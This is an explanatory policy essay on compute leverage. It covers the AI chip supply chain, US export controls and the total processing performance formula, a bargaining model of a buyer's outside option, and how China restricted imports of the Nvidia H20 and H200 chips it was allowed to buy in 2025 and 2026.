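# What happens to compute leverage when restricted buyers refuse the chips they are allowed to buy

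## Who controls the supply of AI chips

Training and running a modern AI model takes a lot of processing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips designed and made by a few companies. Governments with authority over those companies can decide who buys the chips and on what terms. This gives them compute leverage, the ability to change a buyer's behaviour by granting, withholding or setting conditions on access to compute. Since 2022 the United States has used it mainly against China, at first by blocking sales of the best chips and more recently by allowing some of those sales. Some policy researchers also want to use it to win commitments on AI safety.

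### What an AI accelerator does

An AI accelerator, such as Nvidia's H200 or a chip in Huawei's Ascend series, is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI models. A model consists largely of very large tables of learned numbers, called weights. To train the model or get an answer from it, a computer multiplies these tables by others that represent the data. Each multiplication takes an enormous number of identical steps, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. An ordinary processor handles a few of these steps at a time, while an accelerator handles thousands at once and has fast memory beside its arithmetic units to keep them supplied with data.

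Training and running a large AI model both take many chips. An Nvidia H200 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If training a model took 10^26 operations, for example, a single H200 would need about 3,200 years. Twenty thousand of them would need about two months, and longer in practice, since real systems never reach the peak rate. To run the finished model, the chips must hold its weights in memory. A trillion weights at one byte each fill 1,000 gigabytes, and an H200 holds 141, so storing one copy takes eight chips. Developers generally use many times more compute to serve all their users than they used for training, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The research group Epoch AI put the world's total AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the H200's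 predecessor, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

### The supply chain

The supply chain starts with design, where the American company Nvidia leads by a wide margin. Its chip revenue reached $125.7 billion in 2025, almost 74 percent more than second-placed Samsung's, according to heise online's *Chip market grew by over 20 percent in 2025*. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors, which include the H200, at over 90 percent. That figure excludes the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which are a serious alternative for those two firms. AMD is the other large American designer.

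These companies design their chips and send the designs to TSMC in Taiwan to be made. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's advanced fabrication capacity. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12 percent of advanced wafers in 2025. Phones and personal computers account for much of the rest, so an AI chip designer that runs short can outbid a phone maker for capacity.

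High-bandwidth memory (HBM) leaves much less slack, because almost nobody outside AI buys it. These stacked memory chips feed data to the accelerator, and only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply them in volume. All three have effectively sold out, and the shortage will probably last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of the leading American AI chips. Newer designs need more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

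TSMC also joins the memory to the processor, using a technique called CoWoS, which sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit in enough connections. CoWoS was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and capacity remains tight. The consultancy Creative Strategies estimates in *Masters of the Supply Chain* that Nvidia has secured roughly half of 2026 CoWoS output.

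The supply of AI chips depends on chipmaking equipment. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues identified ASML, in the Netherlands, as the only manufacturer of the machines. They noted that factories may be able to make high-end chips without EUV, but significantly less efficiently. Demand for the machines has since grown so much that memory buyers have reportedly offered to pay for the ones SK Hynix uses.

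Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google has about a quarter of the world total, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres outside China, though a US rule of November 2026 now requires licences for this above a certain scale.

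The firms that dominate these steps have their headquarters in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands. None of them is Chinese.

### Compute governance

Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to shape how AI is developed. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, have described the idea most fully. They compared compute with the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and asked which a government could realistically control. Their ratings, given below, are judgements rather than measurements.

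| Input | Easy to detect | Easy to deny to a user | Easy to quantify | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

AI chips are easier to control than algorithms, mostly because they are physical objects. A seller can decline to ship a chip, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, and inspectors can find a building that holds thousands of them because it draws a lot of electricity. A government also needs the cooperation of only the few companies that make the chips.

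The group argued that governments could use this control to see who is building advanced AI, steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them. They also warned that better algorithms could reduce the compute a dangerous system needs, and that controls give buyers a reason to smuggle, find ways round the rules, or decouple by building their own supply chain. They added that supply might not stay concentrated.

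### US controls on China

The American campaign began in October 2022 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. The rules cover advanced AI chips, computers containing them, items for Chinese supercomputers and certain chipmaking equipment. A companion provision, the foreign direct product rule, extends the licensing to chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so the Bureau can control sales of chips from Taiwan. The Bureau later explained that it decided against a six-month delay because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile. During the comment period, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap.

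In October 2023 a second *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened and simplified the Bureau's test for which chips it controls. It set the main threshold at 4,800 on a new measure, total processing performance, with a lower threshold for chips with high performance for their area. Officials would presume against approving any licence for China.

Controls on high-bandwidth memory followed in December 2024. Chinese customers had been large buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped them 7 million stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion, before the restrictions effectively closed the market.

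Nvidia had been selling China the H20, a weaker chip it had designed to comply with US export rules. The Trump administration halted those exports in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government.

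The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law in January 2026. Officials judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders, and shipments there cannot exceed half the number of that chip American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The under secretary in charge, Jeffrey Kessler, said the sales would ["strengthen the American technology ecosystem"](#).

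### Total processing performance

Total processing performance (TPP) determines which of these rules a chip falls under. The Bureau's formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 is there because the industry usually counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the speed a manufacturer advertises. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and weighting by length corrects for this. For example, 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip's score differs between lengths, the highest counts.

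The H200 needs one correction first. Nvidia (2023) advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but a footnote adds "with sparsity", which means that the chip is skipping over zeros in the data. The Bureau counts only dense arithmetic, with no skipping. That halves the speed to 1,979 trillion, the figure in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, and so:

TPP of the H200 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same result. It is more than three times the 2023 threshold, so the H200 still needs a licence, but well under the 21,000 ceiling that the Bureau set in January 2026 for case-by-case review. Using the advertised speed would give 31,664 and wrongly put the chip over that ceiling.

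TPP measures only arithmetic. The H100 and the H200 have the same score, although the H200 has 76 percent more memory and 43 percent more memory bandwidth, which make it noticeably better at serving large models. The January rule therefore also caps memory bandwidth at 6,500 gigabytes a second, above the H200's 4,800.

### A permitted sale that the buyer's government blocks

In their memo *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Jennifer Tang and Gabrielle Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, cite estimates that the new US rule would let Chinese firms buy just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. They also judge the H200 better than Huawei's Ascend chips on software, networking in large clusters and performance per watt.

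Chinese AI companies wanted the H200. In July 2026 their government was considering an allowance of 200,000 chips, less than half of what they had asked for, according to Zafar's *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (2026). The first H200s arrived only in August, under import licences that Chinese officials granted case by case, and Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by mid-November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

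The supplier permits the sale and the buyers' engineers want the chip, but the buyers' own government won't allow the purchase. The case for compute governance rests on how easily a supplier can deny chips to someone who wants them. It applies much less to a government that would rather its companies not have them.

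## Why leverage depends on the buyer's alternatives

When a supplier withholds a chip, the buyer loses the difference in value between that chip and the best the buyer can do without it. Economists call this fallback the outside option. If the fallback is nearly as good as the chip, the supplier has little leverage, whatever its market share.

The economist Albert Hirschman made the basic argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), drawing on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. Trade gives a country power partly by bringing in goods useful in war. It also lets a government hurt its trading partners by stopping the trade, or threatening to, which Hirschman called the influence effect. The effect is stronger when the partner gains more from the trade and would find it harder to replace.

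Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's *Power and Interdependence* (1977) distinguishes sensitivity from vulnerability. A country is sensitive to a disruption if it suffers before it has had time to change its policies, and vulnerable if it goes on suffering afterwards. Two countries that import the same share of their oil may be equally sensitive to a price jump, but if only one has oil of its own to switch to, the other is much more vulnerable. For a chip buyer, sensitivity is the disruption in the first months after a ban, when engineers have to rewrite software for unfamiliar hardware, and vulnerability is the disadvantage that remains once domestic factories have expanded.

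Buyers can also improve their alternatives in advance. Liu and Yang (2025) measured a country's power over a trading partner by how much more the partner relies on its goods than it relies on the partner's, giving less weight to goods that buyers can easily replace. They found that when relations between two countries worsen, governments adjust their trade to gain power before the next dispute.

### Denial, exchange and dependence

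Governments that control chip exports use compute leverage for different purposes. Denial leverage is the ability to slow a buyer down by refusing to sell. It does not require an agreement with the buyer, and denial was the main aim of the US controls of October 2022.

Exchange leverage is the ability to win a commitment, such as one on AI safety, in return for sales. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would loosen controls for countries whose assurances others can verify.

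A supplier gains dependence leverage by selling. The buyer builds its data centres and software around the supplier's product, and the supplier can later cut the buyer off or watch what it does. When American officials defend H200 sales by saying the sales strengthen the American technology ecosystem, they are appealing at least partly to dependence leverage.

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) gave the best-known account of how dependence turns into power, which they call "weaponised interdependence". Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers gain most by connecting where everyone else already is. Banks, for example, arrange international transfers through a single messaging service, SWIFT. A government with legal authority over a hub and suitable institutions at home can collect information from what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and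 shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could cut an adversary off from SWIFT, but Washington had no comparable legal means of making American internet companies cut off other countries.

The United States has a hub in chips, Nvidia, and the institutions to control it. This gives it leverage only while buyers rely mainly on American suppliers. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's electric-vehicle battery industry, points out that no supplier holds a chokepoint over something a country can get by several routes, so governments that control hubs resist their customers' attempts to diversify.

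Dependence also gives less leverage over chip buyers than over banks, because a bank needs SWIFT for every transfer, while a chip keeps working after the sale. A cut-off stops new deliveries and perhaps repairs and software updates, so the buyer feels it gradually as its chips age. Monitoring the buyer is even harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls do not in themselves let the seller check how a buyer uses a chip or whether it has passed the chip on. A supplier that rents out computing power or access to a model has much more leverage, because it can end the service at once.

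### The buyer's calculation

Suppose a supplier offers a government unlimited purchases of its chips, at the market price, in return for some commitment. How much the government would give depends on four quantities:

- A is the country's gain from the imported chips over its outside option, after paying for them.
- D is the value to domestic industry of a guaranteed home market, which the imports would take away. It includes the experience chipmakers gain from large orders and the software that customers write for their chips.
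- p is the chance that the supplier later cuts off supply.
- L is the loss if that happens. It counts only the extra damage to a country that has come to rely on imports, compared with one that never did.

By importing, the country gains A, gives up D and takes on a risk whose expected cost is p times L. The largest commitment its government would give, C, is what remains:

C = A − D − pL

To see how this works, take some invented numbers in arbitrary units: A = 100, D = 30, p = 0.5 and L = 80. Then:

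C = 100 − 30 − (0.5 × 80) = 30

The government would accept any condition that leaves it worse off by less than 30. A supplier that considered only how much better its chips were would expect that limit to be 100.

Now let domestic chips improve until the advantage of the imported ones is half what it was:

C = 50 − 30 − 40 = −20

The government now refuses the chips even if the supplier drops every condition, although the imported chips are still clearly better. In this example, refusal makes sense once A falls below 70, the sum of D and pL, so domestic chipmakers have to close only 30 percent of the gap.

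Better domestic chips would also soften a cut-off, so L should fall along with A. If L halved too, C would be exactly zero. D could rise, because an industry that has just become able to fill large orders may gain more from protection than before, or fall, because a mature industry can win customers without it. China's government evidently thinks D is large. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), it spends about as much on domestic chip manufacturing every year as the US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside in total for the American industry, roughly $50 billion.

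Even a modest risk of a cut-off can change a buyer's decision once A has shrunk. The government in the example would take unconditional access if it put p below 87.5 percent with A at 100, but p would have to be below 25 percent with A at 50. Washington gave buyers reason to put p above 25 percent when it briefly halted H20 sales in 2025. In mid-2026 a US letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A second letter exempted some trusted partners for the more specialised model, and foreign customers regained access to the more widely used one on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. The interruption was short, but it also affected customers in friendly countries.

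A supplier can raise C by making a cut-off less likely. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) similarly concludes that a dominant power can gain by committing to limit its own coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network. In the first example, a believable promise that lowered p from 0.5 to 0.25 would raise C from 30 to 50. But the promise would also reduce the supplier's dependence leverage, which rests on the buyer's fear of being cut off. A government that wants the largest possible commitment today therefore has to give up some of its ability to threaten the buyer later.

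### Why a government might buy only some of the chips

So far the government has had to choose between unlimited imports and none. In practice it can pick a quantity, and the first chips it imports are usually the most valuable. They go to the developers who need them most and hardly compete with domestic factories that have already sold everything they can make. Later ones do less useful work and take more orders away from domestic firms. Splitting the same invented totals into three batches gives:

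| Chips imported | A | D | pL | Net value | Net value if A halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 50 | 5 | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Second batch | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 | −10 |
| Third batch | 20 | 15 | 15 | −10 | −20 |
| All three | 100 | 30 | 40 | 30 | −20 |

With the original numbers, the government does best by allowing two batches and blocking the third. After A halves, it would lose 20 by allowing unlimited access but still gain 10 by allowing only the first batch. A government can therefore firmly pursue import substitution and still allow a small number of imports. The limited H200 allowance that Chinese officials were considering in July 2026 would fit this pattern.

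A government may not need to keep out many imports to protect itself. In an earlier version of their paper, Clayton and colleagues estimated that a dominant country's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input. Moving a fairly small share of purchases elsewhere could therefore make a country much more secure. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) models governments that set targets for supply security, factories and users that adapt to them over the long run, and a rival that can then threaten a trade crisis. The model yields a target that prevents the coercion while restricting trade as little as possible.

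Such preparation can also make a cut-off less likely. ESSEC's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* describes an analysis by Besancenot and Vranceanu in which a country cuts its economic ties with a potential attacker before any conflict. This hurts the country in peacetime but reduces its losses from resisting later, and an attacker who sees that may hold back. For chips, this means that a lower L also reduces p. Besancenot and Vranceanu found that this deterrence works only when the economies are neither too closely nor too loosely connected.

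### Why firms still want to buy

Companies that use AI chips collect most of A but bear little of D or pL, because a protected home market benefits chipmakers such as Huawei, and a cut-off years from now would hit a company's competitors as well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the buyers as a group receive all of A but bear a tenth of D and a quarter of pL. Buying is worth 100 − 3 − 10 = 87 to them in the first example. After A halves, it is worth 50 − 3 − 10 = 37 to them, while the same purchase is worth −20 to their government.

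A company that bought slower domestic chips out of loyalty would fall behind rivals that bought Nvidia's, and its orders alone would do little for Huawei. Domestic chipmakers get a guaranteed market only if a rule binds all the buyers.

Foreign suppliers can exploit the difference between what a firm loses and what its country loses. In a paper on whether a dominant power should pressure companies or their governments, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that it builds power by demanding actions that do little harm to the targeted company but greatly benefit the dominant power. It loses some of that advantage when it deals with the government, but it may gain influence over firms that it couldn't reach directly.

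A government can act on its own calculation only if it can overrule its companies. Hirschman expected industries that depended on trade with a country to lobby for good relations with it. Farrell and Newman likewise argue that a state's ability to resist depends partly on its independence from businesses that want to keep their access. If those businesses are strong enough, the country keeps buying even when C is negative.

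### Why rivals concede less

The formula treats the buyer's loss from a commitment as a one-time loss. Between rivals, giving in can also hurt the buyer later, because the other side may take it as a sign that pressure works. In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Daniel Drezner (1999) argued that this explains why governments often use economic coercion against adversaries and usually get little, but use it less often against allies and get significant concessions. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it about half its pre-war national product, and it still refused to leave. In 1992 Israel agreed to freeze new settlements in return for $10 billion in American loan guarantees. American economic pressure also got South Korea, an ally, to give up its attempt to develop nuclear weapons in the 1970s, whereas North Korea held out for substantial compensation over its nuclear program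 in 1994.

In the model, this adds a cost R for being seen to give way. The government accepts a commitment only if its direct cost plus R is less than C. With C at 30 and R at 20, the supplier can ask only for commitments that cost the buyer less than 10. Expected conflict therefore reduces concessions both through R and by raising the government's estimate of p, since a government that foresees more disputes also expects a cut-off.

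Drezner (1999) examined further problems with offering rewards in *The trouble with carrots*. Governments often turn such offers down, as Pakistan did when the United States offered it aid in return for not testing nuclear weapons. The side offering the reward may be unable to see whether the other has kept its promise. Timing is also an obstacle, because whichever side receives its benefit first has less reason to deliver the rest of what it promised. Under its 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea received fuel oil and investment in two reactors, while the key inspections were not due until the end of the decade. By late 1998 there were signs that North Korea would back out.

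Chips would raise the same difficulty, because the buyer gets the hardware on delivery but has to keep its promise for years. If it breaks the promise, the supplier can withhold only the next shipment, which won't matter if the buyer no longer wants it.

### What refusal does to each kind of leverage

At first, refusal slows the buyer just as an export ban would, because the country goes without A either way. But the supplier doesn't control how long this lasts, because the buyer's government can let the chips in whenever it needs them, provided they are still on sale. In the meantime, the orders go to domestic factories, which reduces A in the future.

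Refusal also makes it harder to say what an export ban achieves. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) recounts the view of David Baldwin, a scholar of economic statecraft, that governments should compare the effect of such measures with what would have happened without them. If China would have kept the H200 out anyway, an American ban on it adds almost nothing. Controls on things China still wants, including high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines, remain effective. Withholding the machines also matters more than withholding chips, because chips last only a few years while a factory can keep producing them for many more. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes stricter limits on sales of the equipment than on sales of chips.

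Exchange leverage weakens most. When C is below zero, the supplier cannot attach conditions to the sale, and threatening to withhold the chips has no effect because the buyer has already refused them. To attach any condition, the supplier would first have to concede something the buyer values by more than the shortfall, such as better chips or easier access to memory.

Dependence leverage fades more slowly, because companies keep using the foreign chips they already have and the software written for those chips. Each new data centre built on domestic chips leaves the supplier less to cut off. Farrell and Newman saw this beginning after the United States shut the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE out of its supply chains in 2018, which appears to have led China's government to rethink its reliance on foreign chipmakers. In their view, countries stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the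 drawbacks, and each use of the network as a weapon adds to the drawbacks.

### Where the model fails

The main weakness is that a supplier can observe only the refusal, not C. A government with C at 30 might refuse anyway, hoping to get the chips with better conditions or none. It forgoes A for as long as it bluffs, so a refusal that continues for years is better evidence that it isn't bluffing than one that lasts a month. Spending that is hard to reverse, such as building factories for domestic accelerators, is even better evidence.

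A government may also refuse the chips because it thinks they are unsafe. It might suspect that they would leak information or that they contain a hidden way to track or disable them. One could count this concern as part of L, but the remedy would be different. A trustworthy inspection of the hardware might reassure officials who fear surveillance, but a promise not to cut off supply would not.

The formula also assumes that the government has a single set of preferences. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* makes a related criticism of Farrell and Newman's theory, which explains a target's response by its position in the network and leaves out its internal politics. An industry ministry may care mostly about D, a security agency about L, and officials who want strong AI companies about A. They could compromise on a small quota or a slow, case-by-case licence. The table predicts the same policies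 for a single government that weighs everything together, so an outsider would have trouble telling the two cases apart. The difference matters to a supplier because a change of ministers could undo a compromise even if the chips stayed the same.

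## How China has refused chips it was allowed to buy

Of the chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell in China, China kept out nearly all the H20s and RTX Pro 6000Ds in 2025 and most of the H200s in 2026. Officials worked largely through window guidance, meaning unpublished instructions that they give companies in meetings and enforce through the approvals those companies need. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from journalists' unnamed sources. Nvidia's accounts are firmer evidence of how much it sold, but not of why China refused the rest.

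### Summonses and private instructions

The Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales in July 2025. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor" risks in the chip, meaning hidden functions that could let an outsider track it or switch it off. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

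The summons did not ban the H20, but buyers could guess that a ban might follow. In 2023 the same regulator had ruled that products from the American memory maker Micron failed a security review, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. A company that installed H20s in its data centre risked having to remove them.

Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed that chip for China to comply with US export limits.

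Large companies obey such instructions because they depend on the agencies that issue them. The Cyberspace Administration also polices their apps and their handling of user data, and other agencies approve their data centres. Window guidance suits the government because it can relax an unpublished instruction without repealing anything, and foreign governments have no published text to challenge at the World Trade Organization, whose rules prohibit most import bans.

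Guidance is limited because it reaches only the companies officials talk to, and its wording leaves room for argument. In January 2026 officials told technology companies not to buy H200s unless necessary, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Beijing Bans Nvidia’s Powerful AI Chips in Leverage Play*. Most AI developers could argue that their purchases were necessary. Companies can also buy through a reseller or rent the chips in another country.

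Chinese government guidance was enough to stop most purchases of the H20. Washington began issuing licences in July 2025 and a few Chinese customers received them, but Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended that month, as Fortune (2025) reported. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, thought the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. By late October it had earned only about $50 million under the licences, according to Game Industry Library (2025). Kress told investors that large orders "never materialized", and blamed both geopolitics and stronger competition inside China, according to climateerinvest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). Nvidia's better-known loss on the H20, a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock, came earlier and resulted from Washington's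 own halt to exports that April.

### Public money, electricity and approved lists

Officials can also steer purchases by attaching conditions to state funding. In November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. Reuters could not establish whether the guidance covered the whole country. Because the guidance works through funding and permits, it has much less influence over data centres that private companies pay for themselves.

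Even publicly backed projects have continued to plan around American chips. A year later, Reuters examined more than 150 procurement notices, contracts and company disclosures and found Chinese projects worth more than 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) that relied on Nvidia processors restricted under US rules (*Jensen Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3 billion in Chinese AI*, 2026). They included ventures backed by local governments, universities and regional computing centres. The total includes planned investments, buildings and power systems, so the chips in place must be worth much less. Some of the projects may also predate the guidance. Still, local officials want AI data centres in their own provinces and may not be eager to enforce a rule that makes them harder to build.

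Local governments have also offered an incentive to use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for some large data centres that used them. Companies had complained that domestic chips needed roughly 30 to 50 percent more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same work. At half price, electricity for a chip that needs 40 percent more would cost 30 percent less than electricity for an H20 at full price.

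This subsidy is a weak incentive because electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI chip. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so it uses about 6,100 kilowatt-hours in a year at full power. At 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price in China's cheaper provinces, that costs about 2,450 yuan, or $340. Chinese companies were offering about $27,000 for an H200 in January 2026. A discount on electricity can remove one objection to a Huawei chip, but it would not persuade a company that valued Nvidia's performance or software. A company also appears able to claim the discount at one site and run foreign chips at another.

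The government also has lists of approved products. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had added AI chips, including models from Huawei and Cambricon, to a procurement list for the first time. The list belongs to a long-running programme to replace foreign computers and software in government bodies and state-owned companies. For these buyers a listed product is the safe choice, and an official who picks something else has to justify it. Private companies such as ByteDance can ignore the list, and they buy most of the chips that matter for advanced AI. Their purchases are the reason Beijing needed something stricter. (For chip factories, it reportedly requires that half of new equipment be domestic.)

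### Customs checks and import approval

Customs officers can stop a chip no matter who ordered it, which closes some of the gaps left by government guidance to companies. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to check semiconductor shipments. They first looked for the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, to make sure that companies had obeyed the instruction to stop ordering them. They later extended the checks to smuggled chips that broke American export rules, which in effect helped to enforce US controls that the Chinese government condemned.

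In 2026 Beijing created a process for letting some chips in. Every H200 purchase needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Companies must state how many chips they need and why, The Straits Times reported in *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). They must also explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, according to Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026).

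Case-by-case licensing gives officials the most control of all the instruments because they can choose the quantity, the buyer and the use. A warning can only discourage purchases, and a customs ban keeps out all chips, including those the government might want. Through licensing, officials also learn a good deal about each company's plans and where domestic chips fall short.

Small quantities of H200s have reached mainland China through intermediaries despite the lack of import approval, according to three people cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. None of them gave a number.

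### The H200 offer and the January block

The United States offered to let China buy the H200, but it capped sales at half the US total and required testing in the United States and a 25 percent payment to the government. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the testing requirement brings the chips to the United States before they go to China, and the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff when they arrive. It probably uses this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

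In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia wrote that it had been unable to pass any of this tariff on to customers and did not expect to. The tariff on a chip sold for $27,000 could come to $6,750 if customs valued the chip at its full price. Nvidia's gross margin across all its products was 75 percent that quarter. At that margin, it would have kept about half the price of an H200 after the tariff and production costs. The terms made sales to China less profitable, but they do not explain why so few took place.

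Chinese companies wanted the H200. By mid-January they had ordered more than two million, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock, according to Modern Diplomacy, which summarised Reuters reporting. The week Washington formally approved the exports, Chinese customs officials told import agents that the H200 could not enter the country. Other officials summoned technology companies to meetings and advised them against buying it. One description of the instruction was "basically a ban for now". The authorities gave no reason and did not say whether it was permanent.

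Beijing softened its refusal within weeks. Before the end of January, it approved orders by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for some 400,000 H200s, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. Officials did not treat smaller companies the same way and encouraged them to use domestic chips.

Yet in May Kress said that Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China and was "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed". By then the US had cleared about ten buyers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com.

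In July, Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they would be able to buy limited numbers of chips. The first substantial deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted most of them to stay off the mainland, and regulators directed the buyers to Hong Kong.

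Hong Kong cannot supply enough electricity for the H200s, according to Tom's Hardware. At 700 watts each, even 600,000 of them would need 420 megawatts, not including the rest of the servers or the cooling. So although the chips could be used in Hong Kong with permission, most could only be stored there. About 600,000 were waiting in the territory by early November, two people told Reuters. These chips lacked Beijing's approval, but they should already have had American licences, because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

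### How many chips got through

These reports seem to contradict each other. Beijing approved 400,000 chips in January, but in July it was still deciding whether to allow even 200,000. Nvidia sold none until the summer, and hundreds of thousands were still pending in November.

The January approval is the hardest to explain. It covered orders, which could still fail at several later stages. MERICS reported that additional security reviews in Washington had delayed exports, so the first hold-up may have been at least partly American. By May the US had issued licences, and Nvidia was blaming China for the hold-up. Nvidia said in its July filing that the Chinese government had restricted the sales and that the company had made only "a fraction of the allowed shipments". The most likely explanation is that the January approval was provisional and that officials replaced it in July with a smaller,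 stricter allowance. Alternatively, the 400,000 figure may have been too high from the start, since it seems to come from people close to the buyers.

Nvidia's revenue gives a rough check on deliveries. Its filing puts shipments of Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H200) to China in the quarter to July at less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue. In the next quarter it sold China $2.4 billion worth. Dividing by $27,000 gives an approximate number of chips:

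| Quarter ending | Hopper sales to China | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026 | None | None |
| 26 July 2026 | Less than $0.9 billion | Fewer than 33,000 |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | 89,000 |

The total is at most about 120,000 chips. This estimate could be somewhat off, because Nvidia may have charged some customers more or less, and the revenue may include other Hopper products. But it is of the same order of magnitude as the reported deliveries and is consistent with an allowance of fewer than 200,000. ByteDance and Tencent's first 20,000 chips would have cost about $540 million, and by November several major internet companies, perhaps including those two, had each received about 10,000.

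At $27,000 each, the 600,000 chips in the Hong Kong stockpile would be worth about $16 billion, almost five times Nvidia's total H200 revenue from China, so most of them cannot be chips that Nvidia had sold and recorded as revenue. Perhaps Nvidia still owned them. Tom's Hardware reported in August that the company was holding around 500,000 H200s that it had built largely for Chinese customers. If so, Nvidia must have expected to sell most of them somewhere, because its charge for surplus H200s in the first half of the year was only $0.4 billion, or $800 a chip if spread over 500,000. The estimate of 600,000 comes from two unnamed people and may also be too high.

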